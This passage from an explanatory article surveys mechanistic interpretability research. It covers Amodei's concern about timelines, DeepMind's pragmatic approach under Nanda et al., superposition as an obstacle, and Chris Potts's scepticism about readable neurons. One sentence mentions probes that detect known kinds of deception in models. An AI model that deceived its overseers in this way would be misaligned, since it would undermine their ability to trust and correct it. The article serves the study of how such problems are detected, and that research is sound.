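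Amodei's largest concern is time. He would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he thinks very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If so, even a solvable engineering problem could be solved too late to matter. Amodei runs a company that hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which is a reason to discount his optimism about the method somewhat. His admission that a complete list might not be useful by itself deserves more weight because it goes against that interest. It also differs from what his colleagues Olah, Turner and Conerly suggested in 2025, which is that interference weights may be the fundamental bottleneck to explaining circuits.

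DeepMind's team has changed its ranking of obstacles the most. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now starts from a specific safety problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. If reading a model's written reasoning or training a probe works, the team sees no need for a dictionary. Under this approach, the main obstacle depends on the chosen problem, and superposition matters only when it prevents progress on that problem.

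This makes progress easier to measure, but gives up the original goal of ruling out problems that nobody has thought to test for. It is much harder to choose a task that measures how much of a model remains unexamined than one that measures how well a probe detects known kinds of deception. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a coauthor of *AxBench*, is also unconvinced that readable neurons will solve this problem. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that he regards Cammarata's essay as mostly a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as they were. His criticism predates the technical studies of November 2026, which supplied much of the missing evidence about individual neurons but did not show how to account for all their combinations.
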